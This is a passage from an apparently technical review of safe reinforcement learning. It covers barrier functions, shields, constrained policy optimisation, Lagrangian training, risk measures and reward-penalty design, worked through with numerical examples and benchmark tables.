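A safety filter can enforce this rule on a learned policy by changing only the commands that break it. At 60 metres, it would raise a braking command from 1 to 2.5 but leave a command of 4 unchanged.

A poor choice of h can make the condition impossible to satisfy. If h is the distance d, its rate of change is −v, which braking cannot alter at once. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the condition would require −20 to be at least −15, which no command can achieve. Ames and colleagues describe an extension for such cases, in which the condition also involves higher derivatives of h.

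Limits on the brakes or motors cause further difficulty. One remedy, used by Singletary and colleagues, is to define h as the margin that a backup manoeuvre would leave. The resulting set depends on the manoeuvre. If the backup manoeuvre is braking at only 3 metres per second squared, h is d − v²/6, and the set excludes a car with d = 60 metres and v = 20 metres per second, even though full braking would stop it in 40 metres.

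The Segway robot had to stay within 15 degrees of upright, with limits on its speed, tilt rate and motor voltage. Barrier functions for the tilt alone would not have enforced the other limits, so the engineers computed the safe set by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and fitted a polynomial to it for use in the filter. When commanded to swing beyond 15 degrees, the robot stayed within the limit with the filter on and exceeded it with the filter off. When kicked, it stayed upright only with the filter on. However, the mathematical guarantee holds only if the fitted polynomial itself satisfies the barrier condition, which a good fit does not ensure.

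### Wrong models and hidden states

Both methods depend on a model of the system. If a disturbance can make h fall faster than the model predicts, the system may leave the set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the system still stays in a slightly larger set. With the linear condition above, a disturbance that lowers dh/dt by up to δ can push h down to −δ/α but no further, as long as the controller can still issue the commands the condition requires. If δ is 1 metre per second and α is 0.5 per second, the car may overrun the boundary by up to 2 metres, so engineers could move the boundary 2 metres toward the safe side.

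The car also needs some braking in reserve. With h = d − v²/10, an overrun of 2 metres at 20 metres per second requires braking of about 5.3 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. If the engineers base h on braking of 4 m/s², the same overrun requires only about 4.2 m/s². This rules out some usable states but lets the car recover from a modelling error.

Engineers also have to choose the largest disturbance to allow for. If they leave out ice, the calculation doesn't cover icy roads. Including ice that limits braking to 1 metre per second squared moves the boundary at 20 metres per second to 212 metres, and the car can hardly drive at that speed in a town. One option is to set a less extreme bound and include the chance of exceeding it in the failure budget.

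Some states are hidden from the controller. The car's camera may not show how slippery the road is, even though the boundary of the unsafe region depends on it. If the controller always assumes the road is wet, it will often brake early on dry roads. If it estimates the grip, engineers need a limit on the estimate's error. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) instead applies barrier functions to the estimation problem. The controller keeps a robot in states where its measurements fit only one estimate. This could keep the robot out of a corridor of identical doors, where it might not be able to tell which door it was facing.

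All these calculations establish that a safe command exists, but not that a trained network issues such commands. Engineers can try to prove that it does, or they can put a filter after the network, which removes the need for that proof.

### Rules about sequences

Some requirements concern the order or timing of events. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast a rule that a water tank must never hold less than 1 litre with a rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A sensor reading can show whether the tank breaks its rule, but the controller needs a record of when the valve opened to determine whether it can be closed yet.

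Engineers can write such rules precisely in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time: X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). Suppose a drone must land within 30 seconds of any low-battery warning. With one step per second, this becomes:

G(warning → F≤30 landed)

Without the deadline, the rule would require only that the drone eventually land, and no flight record could show a violation, because the drone might still land later. Every violation of a safety property shows up after a finite number of steps, and computer scientists call the record of those steps a bad prefix.

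Signal temporal logic applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance. "For the next 20 seconds, the car stays at least 5 metres from the obstacle" becomes:

G[0,20](distance ≥ 5)

Its robustness value, or score, measures how well a trajectory meets the rule. Here, the score is the smallest value of (distance − 5) over the 20 seconds. A car that stops 8 metres away scores 3, and one that stops 4 metres away scores −1. For an "eventually" rule, the score is the largest value over the period. For two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their scores, which can be in different units. If the car has 3 metres to spare on distance and 0.5 metres per second on speed, the combined score is 0.5, which means little unless engineers first put the two quantities on a common scale.

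Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a closely related number, V. If ℓ is the distance minus 5, V is the highest robustness the controller can guarantee for this rule under the worst disturbance.

Neither logic expresses how often a rule may fail. Probabilistic computation tree logic adds that. The drone's limit on losses of separation, starting from the beginning of an encounter, becomes:

P≤0.0007[F loss of separation]

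In words, the probability that the drone ever loses separation during the encounter is at most 7 in 10,000. Developers can also derive a reward from a temporal logic formula, but the formula is still the requirement.

### Adding the history to the state

The drone's height does not show whether it is late to land, but an automaton can track this. An automaton is a small machine with a finite number of states that changes state as events occur. The landing rule needs 32 states: one for "no landing due", 30 for the seconds from 0 to 29 since the warning, and one for "violated". Simpler rules need fewer. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action three times in a row. An automaton for this rule only needs to count to three.

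Engineers then pair each state of the drone with each state of the automaton. For example, (50 metres, 10 seconds since the warning) is one state of the combined system, called the product. Violations of the rule now correspond to a set of product states, so the definitions used for collisions also apply here. The failure set contains the states marked "violated", and the unsafe region contains the states from which a violation is inevitable.

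If the drone can descend at up to 2 metres per second, it can still meet the deadline s seconds after the warning only if:

height ≤ 2 × (30 − s)

Two seconds after the warning, a drone at 50 metres has enough time, because it could descend 56 metres before the deadline. After 10 seconds, it could descend only 40 metres, so a drone still at 50 metres is in the unsafe region although it has not yet missed the deadline. The product also satisfies the Markov condition if the drone's own state does, so a policy that receives both the drone's state and the automaton's state as input has the information it needs to follow the rule. However, a 32-state automaton can multiply the number of states by up to 32.

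### Shields

A shield blocks actions that would lead into the unsafe region. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to RL from earlier work on software. They build the shield from an automaton for the rule and a simplified model of the environment, then treat the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. A solver removes the states from which the environment can force a violation on the next step. It then repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force the system into a removed state, until no such states are left. The remaining states are the winning region, a controlled invariant set of the product of the automaton and the model.

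Under this procedure, the shield stops the drone from climbing above 60 metres even before any warning, although the original rule contains no such limit. A warning could come at any moment, and the drone can descend only 60 metres in the 30 seconds after it.

A pre-emptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before each decision, while a post-posed shield lets the policy choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Both can operate during and after training, without access to the policy's weights. Alshiekh and colleagues aim for minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it could endanger safety.

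The guarantee holds only if the simplified model includes everything the real environment can do that affects the rule. If an updraught slows the drone's descent to 1.5 metres per second, the safe height falls to 45 metres, and a shield designed for a descent of 2 metres per second will allow the drone to climb too high. The model can omit details that do not affect the rule, such as the colour of the landing pad, which keeps the calculation manageable even when the policy itself uses camera images.

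### Shields that learn the risk

A worst-case shield may forbid almost every action if a rare event could cause a violation from nearly any state. It also needs a model in advance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses both problems by allowing a small risk and, where necessary, learning the size of that risk.

RECREG trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations, both on product states. Before each action, the shield evaluates the probability of a violation if the system took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this probability is below that step's limit, ε_t, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The aim is to keep the total probability of a violation at or below ε.

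In their main safety theorem, Goodall and Belardinelli claim that the shielded system meets its safety target however bad the task policy is, if two conditions hold. The backup's own risk from the starting state must be below ε, and the limits for all the steps must add up to no more than ε.

The theorem is not quite right as stated, because the backup can use up part of the allowed risk before the task policy takes over. Suppose ε is 10 per cent, with a limit of 5 per cent for each of two steps. In the first step, every action has a 9 per cent chance of causing a violation. In the second, the backup is safe, but the task policy proposes an action with a 4.9 per cent risk. Both conditions hold, since the backup's total risk is 9 per cent. The shield rejects the task policy's first action, so the backup acts and takes the 9 per cent risk. The shield then allows the task policy's second action,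 because its risk is below 5 per cent. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or about 13.5 per cent, which exceeds ε.

Each action that the shield allows adds at most ε_t to the backup's starting risk, so the total risk is at most the starting risk plus the sum of the limits ε_t. To correct the original conditions, developers must keep this upper bound no larger than ε. The correction makes little difference if the starting risk is close to zero, but in the worst case the original conditions allow nearly twice the intended risk.

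RECREG can estimate the risk in three ways. In exact mode, developers supply the transition probabilities, so the shield works from the start of training. In model-based mode, the system estimates the probabilities by counting what happens after each action. In model-free mode, it learns the risk directly. All three assume that if an action is too risky, the excess risk will appear within some fixed number of steps. This assumption is reasonable for a car that has passed its last chance to stop, because the collision follows soon afterwards.

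The guarantee for the model-based mode requires the learner to visit each combination of state and action a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)² × |S|, where H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε′ is the permitted error and |S| is the number of states. In the experiment with a small version of Pacman, H was 20, ε′ was 0.0005 and |S| was 8,124, which gives about 13 trillion visits to each combination, before a constant and a logarithmic factor. The convergence proofs for the learned modes assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that a correct shield would block, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real vehicle.

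Goodall and Belardinelli report results for all three modes in four small environments. The table gives the average probability that an episode contained no violation:

| Environment | Target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 20 states | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Bridge crossing, 400 states | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Colour Bomb V2, 225 states and a 22-state automaton | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
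| Mini Pacman, 8,124 states | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.894 |

The Colour Bomb rule depends on history. After the agent reaches one kind of square, it has 10 steps to reach another kind and stay there for two steps. The exact mode keeps violations within the permitted rate except in media streaming, where it misses by about one standard error. The learned modes do worse as the problems grow. In Mini Pacman, the model-free version broke the rule in more than a tenth of episodes, ten times the permitted rate. The model-based version came close to the permitted rate, but its average reward was only 0.06 out of 1 because it rarely collected the food.

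Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the learned modes meet the constraint in "almost all cases", but their results for the stricter targets do not support this. Five of the nine tasks in their full comparison have a target of 0.99. Across the two learned modes, eight of the ten results for these tasks fall short on average, some by an amount within the statistical error. The appendix also gives a lower target of 0.975 for the three Colour Bomb V2 tasks. If that target is used for them, four of the ten results fall short.

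They also tested a version with neural networks on the video game Seaquest, in which the player controls a submarine. One rule, which has the same form as the drone's landing rule, requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. With a shield, the violation rate fell from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000, and the average score rose slightly, from 2,440 to 2,700. If the rate counts violations per step, the shielded submarine still broke a rule about once every 4,000 steps. The theorem gives no useful limit on the risk over a full episode, because the developers allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step. Those risks add up to 1 after 100 steps, and an episode can last 27,000 steps.

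## Constraints and how often they may be exceeded

The shields in RECREG limit the probability of a violation. Other methods limit the average amount of harm or its worst cases, and a policy can satisfy one kind of limit while badly breaking another. Engineers who write "no more than 20 seconds in unsafe zones" therefore have to specify whether they mean on average, in 99 missions out of 100, or in every mission.

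### The constrained decision process

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c at each step, and a limit on it, to the ordinary decision process. In the examples below, the cost is 1 for every second in an unsafe zone and 0 otherwise. The most common version of the task is:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the missions the policy might experience, γ_c is the discount factor for the cost, and d is the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven kinds of constraint. It explains that this one is popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the same learning methods can handle both.

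### One limit, two policies

Suppose a vehicle's missions last up to 300 seconds and it may spend 20 of them in unsafe zones. Policy A always spends 15 seconds there. Policy B spends 5 seconds in 85 per cent of missions and 80 seconds in the rest, for a mean of 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 80 = 16.25 seconds. If C is the total for one mission, without discounting, the main kinds of limit give these results:

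| Kind of limit | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ 20 | Meets it (15) | Meets it (16.25) |
| Probability of exceeding the total | P(C > 20) ≤ 0.1 | Meets it (0) | Breaks it (0.15) |
| Conditional value at risk | Mean of the worst tenth ≤ 20 | Meets it (15) | Breaks it (80) |
| Total with no exceptions | P(C > 20) = 0 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Probability of any exposure | P(C > 0) ≤ 0.1 | Breaks it (1) | Breaks it (1) |
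| Limit at every step | c = 0 at every step, with probability 1 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst share ε of missions. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard formula:

CVaR_ε = min over η of {η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/ε}

For the worst tenth of policy B's missions, the minimum is 80 seconds, at η = 80. The worst fifth also includes some 5-second missions, so its mean is (0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 5)/0.2 = 61.25 seconds.

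A limit at every step is more useful for a quantity that varies by degree, such as speed. Wachi and colleagues also describe a weaker version, which limits the average cost at each step. For example, it might allow no more than 5 per cent of missions to be in a zone at any second. That limits the mean total time in the zones to 15 seconds, but the same 5 per cent of missions could stay in them for all 300 seconds.

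If the only constraint is a limit on the mean, training may produce a policy like B. Suppose one route earns a reward of 10 with 5 seconds of exposure, another earns 13 with 15 seconds, and a short cut earns 40 with 80 seconds. Always taking the 15-second route earns 13. Taking the short cut in one mission out of five, and the 5-second route otherwise, earns an average of 16 with a mean exposure of 20 seconds. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object to limits on the mean because the best solution may combine rare catastrophes with overcautious behaviour the rest of the time.

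A limit on the mean does put some limit on violations, through Markov's inequality. If a share p of missions spend at least x seconds in the zones, those missions alone contribute at least px to the mean, so:

P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C]/x

For policy B and x = 20, the inequality gives an upper bound of 16.25/20, or 81 per cent, but the true figure is 15 per cent. If engineers know only that the mean is at most 20, the bound is 100 per cent, which is useless. They can't get a much lower bound without more information, because a policy that spends 21 seconds in the zones in 95 per cent of missions and none in the rest has a mean of 19.95. To guarantee violations in fewer than 1 per cent of missions from the mean alone, the engineers would have to limit the mean to 0.2 seconds.

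### Which limits imply which

If C never exceeds 20, the mean of C over the worst tenth of missions cannot exceed 20 either. If that worst-tenth mean is at most 20, then the overall mean is also at most 20 and, as Tangri and Calliess note, C exceeds 20 in no more than a tenth of missions.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Policy B meets the limit on the mean but exceeds 20 seconds too often. A policy that spends 250 seconds in the zones in a tenth of missions, and no time there in the rest, meets the 10 per cent limit on violations, but its mean is 25 seconds.

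Wachi and colleagues also link the expected number of unsafe steps to the probability of any unsafe step. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step, which is the expected number of unsafe steps, by the same addition as in the drone's failure budget. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of any exposure at or below 1 per cent. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. A policy that enters a zone in 1 per cent of missions and stays for 30 seconds has an expected number of 0.3, so it exceeds the limit even though its probability of exposure is only 1 per cent.

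They also show how to turn a limit on the total into a limit at every step. If the vehicle has used 18 of its 20 seconds, the next step may use at most 2. The total stays within 20 seconds exactly when no step uses more than the remaining allowance. As with the drone's landing deadline, the controller can follow this rule if its state includes the history it needs, which here is the remaining allowance.

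Wachi and colleagues similarly claim that, for averages, one can always replace a limit on the expected total cost with limits on the expected cost at each step. This fails if engineers have to fix the step limits in advance. Suppose a mission has two steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and the expected total may not exceed 1. One policy incurs a cost of 1 only in the first step, and another only in the second. Step limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow a policy with a total cost of 2. The proof avoids this problem by setting each step's limit according to the cost the policy itself has incurred so far, so the limits change with the policy.

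### What discounting does to a limit

With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, 20 seconds of exposure count as 18.2 at the start of a mission but only 2.4 if they begin 200 seconds later. A vehicle that enters a zone after 200 seconds and never leaves has a discounted total of at most 0.99²⁰⁰/(1 − 0.99), or 13.4, so it never reaches a limit of 20.

Discounting also makes the expected number of unsafe steps a poor guide to the probability of exposure, because a late violation adds little to the total. Discounting a reward makes sense if later benefits matter less, but heat damages cargo as much in the fifth minute as in the first. For missions of finite length, engineers can set γ_c to 1, as Tangri and Calliess do in their experiments.

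Developers who discount the cost have to convert the limit too. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted sum, and that the limit and the cost must be on the same scale. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. At that constant rate, the discounted total with γ_c = 0.99 is only 2.5. If they leave the limit at 25, a policy could incur ten times that average cost at every step and still pass.

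### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training turns the limit into a price. The learner maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and the training program adjusts the price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max{0, λ + η × (measured mean cost − d)}

Suppose the limit d is 20 seconds, the step size η is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. If the current policy's mean exposure is 35 seconds, λ rises to 0.65, which increases the penalty for exposure and trains the policy to avoid the zones. If the mean then falls to 12 seconds, λ drops to 0.57, and the reward counts for somewhat more relative to the penalty.

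These adjustments can make the policy swing back and forth across the limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute this partly to the fall in λ, which lets the reward draw a policy back out of the safe set soon after it enters. They suggest that the learner's reward estimates may also be unreliable there, because it has trained mostly on unsafe policies. The swings would be even larger if the program chose the best λ for the current policy at each update. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this λ is zero when the cost is below the limit and the maximum when it is above.

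The update rule bounds the average excess over training, but not the excess of any single policy. Each update raises λ by at least the step size η times the excess over the limit. If λ starts at zero, the average excess over K updates is therefore at most λ/(ηK), where λ is the final value. With a final λ of 2, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 updates, the average excess is at most 0.02 seconds. But a learner that alternates between policies with means of 0 and 40 seconds also averages the permitted 20 seconds, and if the developers stop training at the wrong moment, they deploy a policy with twice the permitted mean.

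This guarantee is useful only if the multiplier also stays bounded. In its analysis of average violations, *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) makes the standard assumptions that costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit by a margin. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a case where no such policy exists. Its RL controllers heat buildings and must keep the temperature within a comfortable range. The limit on violations is zero, but an episode can start outside that range, so every policy has some violation. In all ten runs, the multiplier rose to its maximum of 100 and stayed there. The two RL controllers left 7.49 and 12.65 kelvin-hours of discomfort, compared with 4.34 for a controller that planned ahead with a model.

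Allowing a few kelvin-hours would let the multiplier settle, but it would change the requirement, because five hours at one degree outside the range would count the same as one hour at five degrees. To keep a separate limit for every state, Lagrangian training needs a multiplier for each one, and developers approximate these multipliers with a second neural network. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training that network in the standard way causes severe oscillations, and adding a quadratic penalty reduces them.

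A trained policy can also exceed its violation budget by a wide margin. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a policy to choose how long to wait before a controller's next update. One version was trained by the Lagrangian method with a violation budget of 1 per cent. On a simulated quadrotor, its best checkpoint broke the hard safety rule at a rate of 35 per cent, and its final checkpoint at 59 per cent. In another version, run-time assurance overrode every action that would have broken the rule.

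### Constrained policy optimisation

Instead of setting a price, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, tries to keep every new policy within the limit. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward under two conditions:

- The estimated expected cost is at most d.
- The new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's by at most δ, according to a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

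The second condition is necessary because the cost estimate comes from missions flown with the old policy and becomes less reliable the more the new policy differs from it. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, CPO takes a step that reduces the cost instead.

The theory limits how far an update can overshoot. If the costs are bounded and the estimates are exact, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most:

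d + α × √(2δ) × γ_c/(1 − γ_c)²

Here α is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from taking one action chosen by the new policy and then following the old one. With δ = 0.01, γ_c = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the permitted overshoot is about 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. The bound also leaves out the estimation errors that occur in real training.

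Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of safety for CPO or the common Lagrangian methods, either during training or after convergence. Among the methods that limit an expected total while learning by trial and error, they list only DOPE as having a guarantee for both periods. In a simulator, violations during training do no harm, so the behaviour of the finished policy matters more.

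### Training for rare violations

Neither method has to limit the mean. Developers can give CPO a cost of 1 for each mission that exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of a violation. Learning from this cost is difficult because violations are rare. If 2 per cent of missions exceed the limit, a batch of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of containing no violations.

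Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, avoids counting violations by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every mission helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality says that, if μ is below the limit ℓ:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

If a policy has a mean exposure of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, then by Cantelli's inequality at most 4/(4 + 100), or about 3.8 per cent, of its missions can reach 20 seconds. Markov's inequality gives a limit of 50 per cent. Canary changes the policy in small steps, as CPO does, and is designed to keep Cantelli's bound below the target.

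The target in the experiments was a violation probability of at most 2 per cent. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a robot that must avoid hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. The table gives the average violation probability over the second half of training, in 30 runs of each method:

| Method | What it limits | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
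| PPO | Nothing | 69.4% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| CPO | Violation probability | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| CPPO | CVaR | 4.8% | 4.5% | 35.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Canary | Cantelli's bound | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

A policy that meets the CVaR limit should in theory also meet the limit on violations, but the two methods that aimed for the CVaR limit exceeded the violation limit in four of the six results. Canary met the violation limit on average in every environment, although 8 of its 90 runs exceeded it. It earned less reward than CPO in every environment, with 81 against 203 in EcoAnt.

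Assuming that costs are normally distributed would be a serious mistake here. For Canary's policies in EcoAnt, the typical limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. Under a normal distribution, about one mission in a billion would violate that limit, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead limit the expected excess, the average amount by which missions go over the budget. For policy B, this is 0.15 × 60 = 9 seconds. On a simulated car, a version of their agent that limited the mean cost kept it just below the budget, but the cost often exceeded the budget and was sometimes more than twice the budget. Limiting the expected excess reduced it almost to zero, with a relatively small loss of reward.

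### Benchmark results

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks in which simulated robots move to a goal while avoiding hazards. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat more sophisticated ones in early comparisons on Safety Gym. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced its successor, which adds robots that must walk or run without exceeding a speed limit.

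Liu and colleagues tested nine training methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 on the mean cost of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Each result comes from 500 episodes, 100 for each of five trained policies. SAC and TD3 are two standard RL algorithms, and where a row covers both, the SAC figure comes first:

| Method | Tasks within the limit, out of 8 | Cost on PointGoal (mean ± standard deviation) |
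|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 4 and 5 | 21.3 ± 24.4 and 24.1 ± 22.0 |
| Lagrangian with a smoother price update (PID) | 5 and 6 | 26.5 ± 24.0 and 23.1 ± 21.8 |
| CVPO | 7 | 24.9 ± 25.3 |
| CPO | 2 | 19.4 ± 41.4 |
| CUP | 6 | 18.5 ± 24.6 |
| SGPC | 8 and 8 | 12.6 ± 16.7 and 9.6 ± 12.6 |

SGPC is Liu and colleagues' own method. When the learner predicts that an action would put the policy over the limit, SGPC tries small random changes to the action and pulls the policy towards the best of them. The weight on this guidance does not fall when the policy becomes safe, which is meant to prevent the swings. Liu and colleagues note that CPO and CUP may need more training than the experiment gave them.

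A reader cannot tell from the means how many episodes stayed below the limit of 25. The SAC version of SGPC on PointGoal had a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7. By Cantelli's inequality, up to 64 per cent of its episodes could have reached the limit. The true share is probably much lower, but an engineer with a per-mission requirement would need a count of the episodes that reached it.

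A larger comparison gives a different picture of the Lagrangian approach. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a faster simulator and trained each method for 500 million steps, usually with ten runs per task. They tested seven safe-RL methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. These are the shares of tasks with a mean cost below 25 for PPO and four of the others:

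| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores the cost | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| PPOSauté | 38% | 25% | 12% |

The Lagrangian version met the limit on 23 of the 24 tasks, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods on only 2, compared with 8 for P3O. PPOSauté gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and aims to keep every episode within the limit, but it exceeded even the much weaker limit on the mean in three-quarters of the tasks.

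Tomilin and colleagues define a safe policy as one whose expected discounted cost is within the limit from every starting state. However, they judge safety by the average undiscounted cost over 128 episodes, so a policy could pass while exceeding the limit from some starting states. Yu and colleagues also report averages for their tests on the HASARD benchmark. Their policies met their cost budgets in all six settings, and in several they earned more reward at a lower cost than human players.

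### What a complete constraint must state

A complete version of the vehicle's requirement might be: "For each depot, in the declared operating domain, the vehicle shall spend more than 20 seconds in unsafe zones between departure and arrival in at most 1 mission in 100. The evidence shall support this with 95 per cent confidence." Each part excludes something that a shorter requirement would allow:

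- **Quantity:** The requirement counts seconds in the zones. If the centre of a zone is more harmful than its edge, the engineers should limit the dose instead.
- **Period:** The count covers one mission, without discounting. A limit of 200 seconds per day would allow an 80-second mission if the day's other nine took 5 seconds each.
- **Population:** The limit applies to each depot, so the fleet average can't mask a bad one, as it could with the drone's route past the gliding club.
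- **Statistic:** The requirement limits the share of missions that exceed 20 seconds, so a low average can't compensate for frequent violations.
- **Limit:** It needs two numbers, 20 seconds and 1 mission in 100.
- **Confidence:** A sample of missions can look safer than the policy really is, so the requirement says how strong the evidence must be.

Confidence can matter even for a limit on the mean. Lim and Yoo add a safety margin to the measured mean cost before comparing it with the limit. For N independent missions, with a sample variance of S² and a cost that can never exceed R, the margin for sampling error is:

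√(2S² ln(2/δ)/N) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

The true mean exceeds the measured mean by more than this margin with a probability of at most δ. Suppose engineers test policy B and the measured mean and variance equal the true values, 16.25 seconds and about 717. With R = 300 seconds and δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 missions is 4.9 seconds, which brings the total to 21.1. The engineers cannot yet claim that B meets even the limit of 20 on the mean. After 10,000 missions, the margin falls to 1 second and they can make that claim. If the test missions differ from the ones the vehicle will perform, Lim and Yoo's method requires a further margin for that difference. Testing more missions of the same kind would not reduce this further margin.

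## Reward and what it can say about safety

A limit such as "more than 20 seconds in unsafe zones in at most 1 mission in 100" needs a separate cost signal and a training method that can handle it. Many developers do something simpler and subtract a penalty from the reward when something bad happens. They can defend this by arguing that a large enough penalty expresses any safety requirement. The argument has three premises:

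- If the penalty is large enough, the policy with the highest expected return meets the requirement.
- Training finds a policy with the highest expected return, or close to it.
- The reward can register every breach of the requirement, so there is always something to penalise.

### A penalty sets a price

Suppose a vehicle can take a safe route, with a return of 5, or a faster one, with a return of 6 if it arrives and −10 if it crashes. If the faster route has a crash probability of p, its expected return is:

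6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p

This is more than 5 whenever p is below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. A crash return of −10 therefore makes the faster route the better choice even if the vehicle crashes on one trip in 17, though −10 may look severe next to 5 and 6.

To tolerate a crash rate of at most q, the developers need a crash return of 6 − 1/q:

| Tolerated crash rate | Crash return |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | −10 |
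| 1 in 100 | −94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9,994 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −999,994 |

These figures hold only while the faster route is worth one point more. If roadworks cut the return of the safe route from 5 to 2 and the crash return stays at −9,994, the tolerated crash rate rises to 4 in 10,000. A fixed penalty therefore permits more crashes when the riskier route offers a larger gain, although the requirement is 1 in 10,000 whatever the traffic. Discounting also raises the tolerated rate, to about 13 in 10,000 if the crash comes five seconds after the vehicle gains its extra point and counts for only 8 per cent of its nominal penalty, as in the earlier example.

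Developers could keep raising the penalty. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough penalty does make the one with the fewest crashes the best. But if the vehicle can stay parked, that policy is to stay parked. A smaller penalty may not select the right policy either. Suppose there are three routes and the limit is 1 crash in 10,000:

| Route | Return on arrival | Crashes per 10,000 trips |
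|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 5 | 0 |
| Main road | 6 | 0.9 |
| Short cut | 20 | 5 |

A learner that had to pick one route under an explicit limit on crashes would choose the main road, the best single route within that limit. But no crash penalty gives the main road the highest expected return. The short cut has the highest until the crash return reaches about −30,000, and beyond that the safe route does.

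### What a penalty of ten thousand does to learning

At the start of training, the policy drives badly. If it crashes on half its trips, a crash return of −9,994 gives it an average return of −4,994, while a parked vehicle gets about zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the objection that realistic penalties may therefore teach the vehicle to stay parked. The current policy is in fact too dangerous to drive with, but a vehicle that stays parked never collects the experience it needs to improve.

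A better policy creates the opposite problem, because crashes become too rare to learn from. When the faster route has a crash rate of 1 in 10,000, its expected return is 5, the same as the safe route's. But a batch of 1,000 trips has a 90 per cent chance of containing no crash, in which case its average return is 6. Most of the other batches contain one crash and average −4, so no batch averages close to 5. The standard deviation of the return is about 100, so estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.1 takes about a million trips. Dividing every reward by 10,000 makes the numbers easier to handle but does not reduce the noise relative to the difference between the routes.

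Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty is a temporary training aid, and keeping it permanently would change the task.

### The crash rates that published rewards accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and examined 10 of them in detail. They developed eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

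| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of the 19 papers |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving is no better than staying parked | The other 2 rewards accept a crash every 1.02 km and every 0.11 km |
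| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | A racing car that always keeps to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward leaves out | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
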